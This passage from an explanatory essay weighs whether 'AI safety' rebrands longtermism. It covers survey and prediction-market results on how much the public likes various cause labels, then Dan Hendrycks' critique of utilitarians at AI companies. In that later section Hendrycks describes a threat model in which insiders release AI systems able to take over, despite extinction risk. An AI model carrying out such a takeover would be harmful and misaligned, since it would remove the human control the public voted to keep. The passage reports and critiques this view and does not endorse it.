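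About 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together. Some of their average scores are below, with the share of people Rethink Priorities would expect to rate AI safety above each of the others.

| | Average liking (1–7) | Share expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
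| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

The label explains only part of this gap. The American study described longtermism as a moral view about effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while it described catastrophic risk by listing familiar dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. People may well prefer the second idea under any name. But the Americans who saw only the names also disliked "longtermism".

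The remaining study is less encouraging for Nanda and Zabel's blunt warning about death. About 1,400 Americans each saw one of two versions of several causes. For AI, the milder version was about making it safe "through research and regulation", and the more controversial one mentioned the extinction of humanity. People generally preferred the milder versions, though for some causes the wording made little difference. "AI safety" may be popular partly because the term doesn't specify a date or a disaster.

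Rethink Priorities warned readers not to rely heavily on these pilots, which could detect only large differences and whose results depended on the exact descriptions used. The pilots also measured liking without giving participants a chance to join anything, and people can like the sound of a cause without giving it time or money.

The researchers also set up prediction markets to see whether people could have guessed the results. Traders got four of the six questions wrong. For example, they expected the British public to prefer effective altruism to reducing global catastrophic risks. But they gave a 70% chance that Americans would like "existential risk reduction" better than "longtermism", and Americans did. So someone in 2023 could probably have guessed that "longtermism" was unpopular, which makes a public-relations motive for dropping the word plausible. People may also have dropped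 it because it was inaccurate.

### Hendrycks against the utilitarians

In *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attacks utilitarians at AI companies. He calls longtermism an offshoot of utilitarianism and utilitarian influence in the industry a "severe insider threat". He imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge of AI, and that utilitarian employees who think AI systems would govern better might be tempted to release systems able to take over, even at some risk of extinction. Hendrycks wants the US government to stop such employees from shaping AI once companies depend less on individual researchers.

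His alternative, which he calls Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected to that person. Under this view, a parent may care far more about her own child than about a stranger, and humans may put other humans ahead of machines. This is almost the opposite of the impartial concern for all future beings that critics attribute to safety advocates.

Hendrycks is therefore a poor fit for the rebranding charge. He organised the most famous warning about extinction, and Open Philanthropy funded his organisation, as it did many longtermists. Yet he publicly rejects their moral premise and quotes Torres, one of its fiercest critics, to explain what is wrong with it. Since he could accept this funding and still reject longtermism, shared funding is weak evidence of shared beliefs.

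But he agrees with the critics about other people. He claims that effective altruists hold the leading positions in alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic has the highest concentration of utilitarians. If so, people inside the companies still hold the old moral view, whatever they now call it. He cites Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one researcher's guess. Even a utilitarian who wanted a universe full of happy machines would need to solve alignment first, because an AI with the wrong goals might not promote anyone's happiness, including that of other AIs.

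An essay from 2026 also can't show what Hendrycks believed in May 2023, when he asked others to sign the extinction statement. By 2026, effective altruism had become a target for the Trump administration, and a safety advocate who wanted the government's help had something to gain by distancing himself from the movement. A determined critic could call this rebranding too, but the charge would differ from the original one, because Hendrycks is asking the government to keep people with longtermist priorities away from AI, not offering those priorities under a more popular name.
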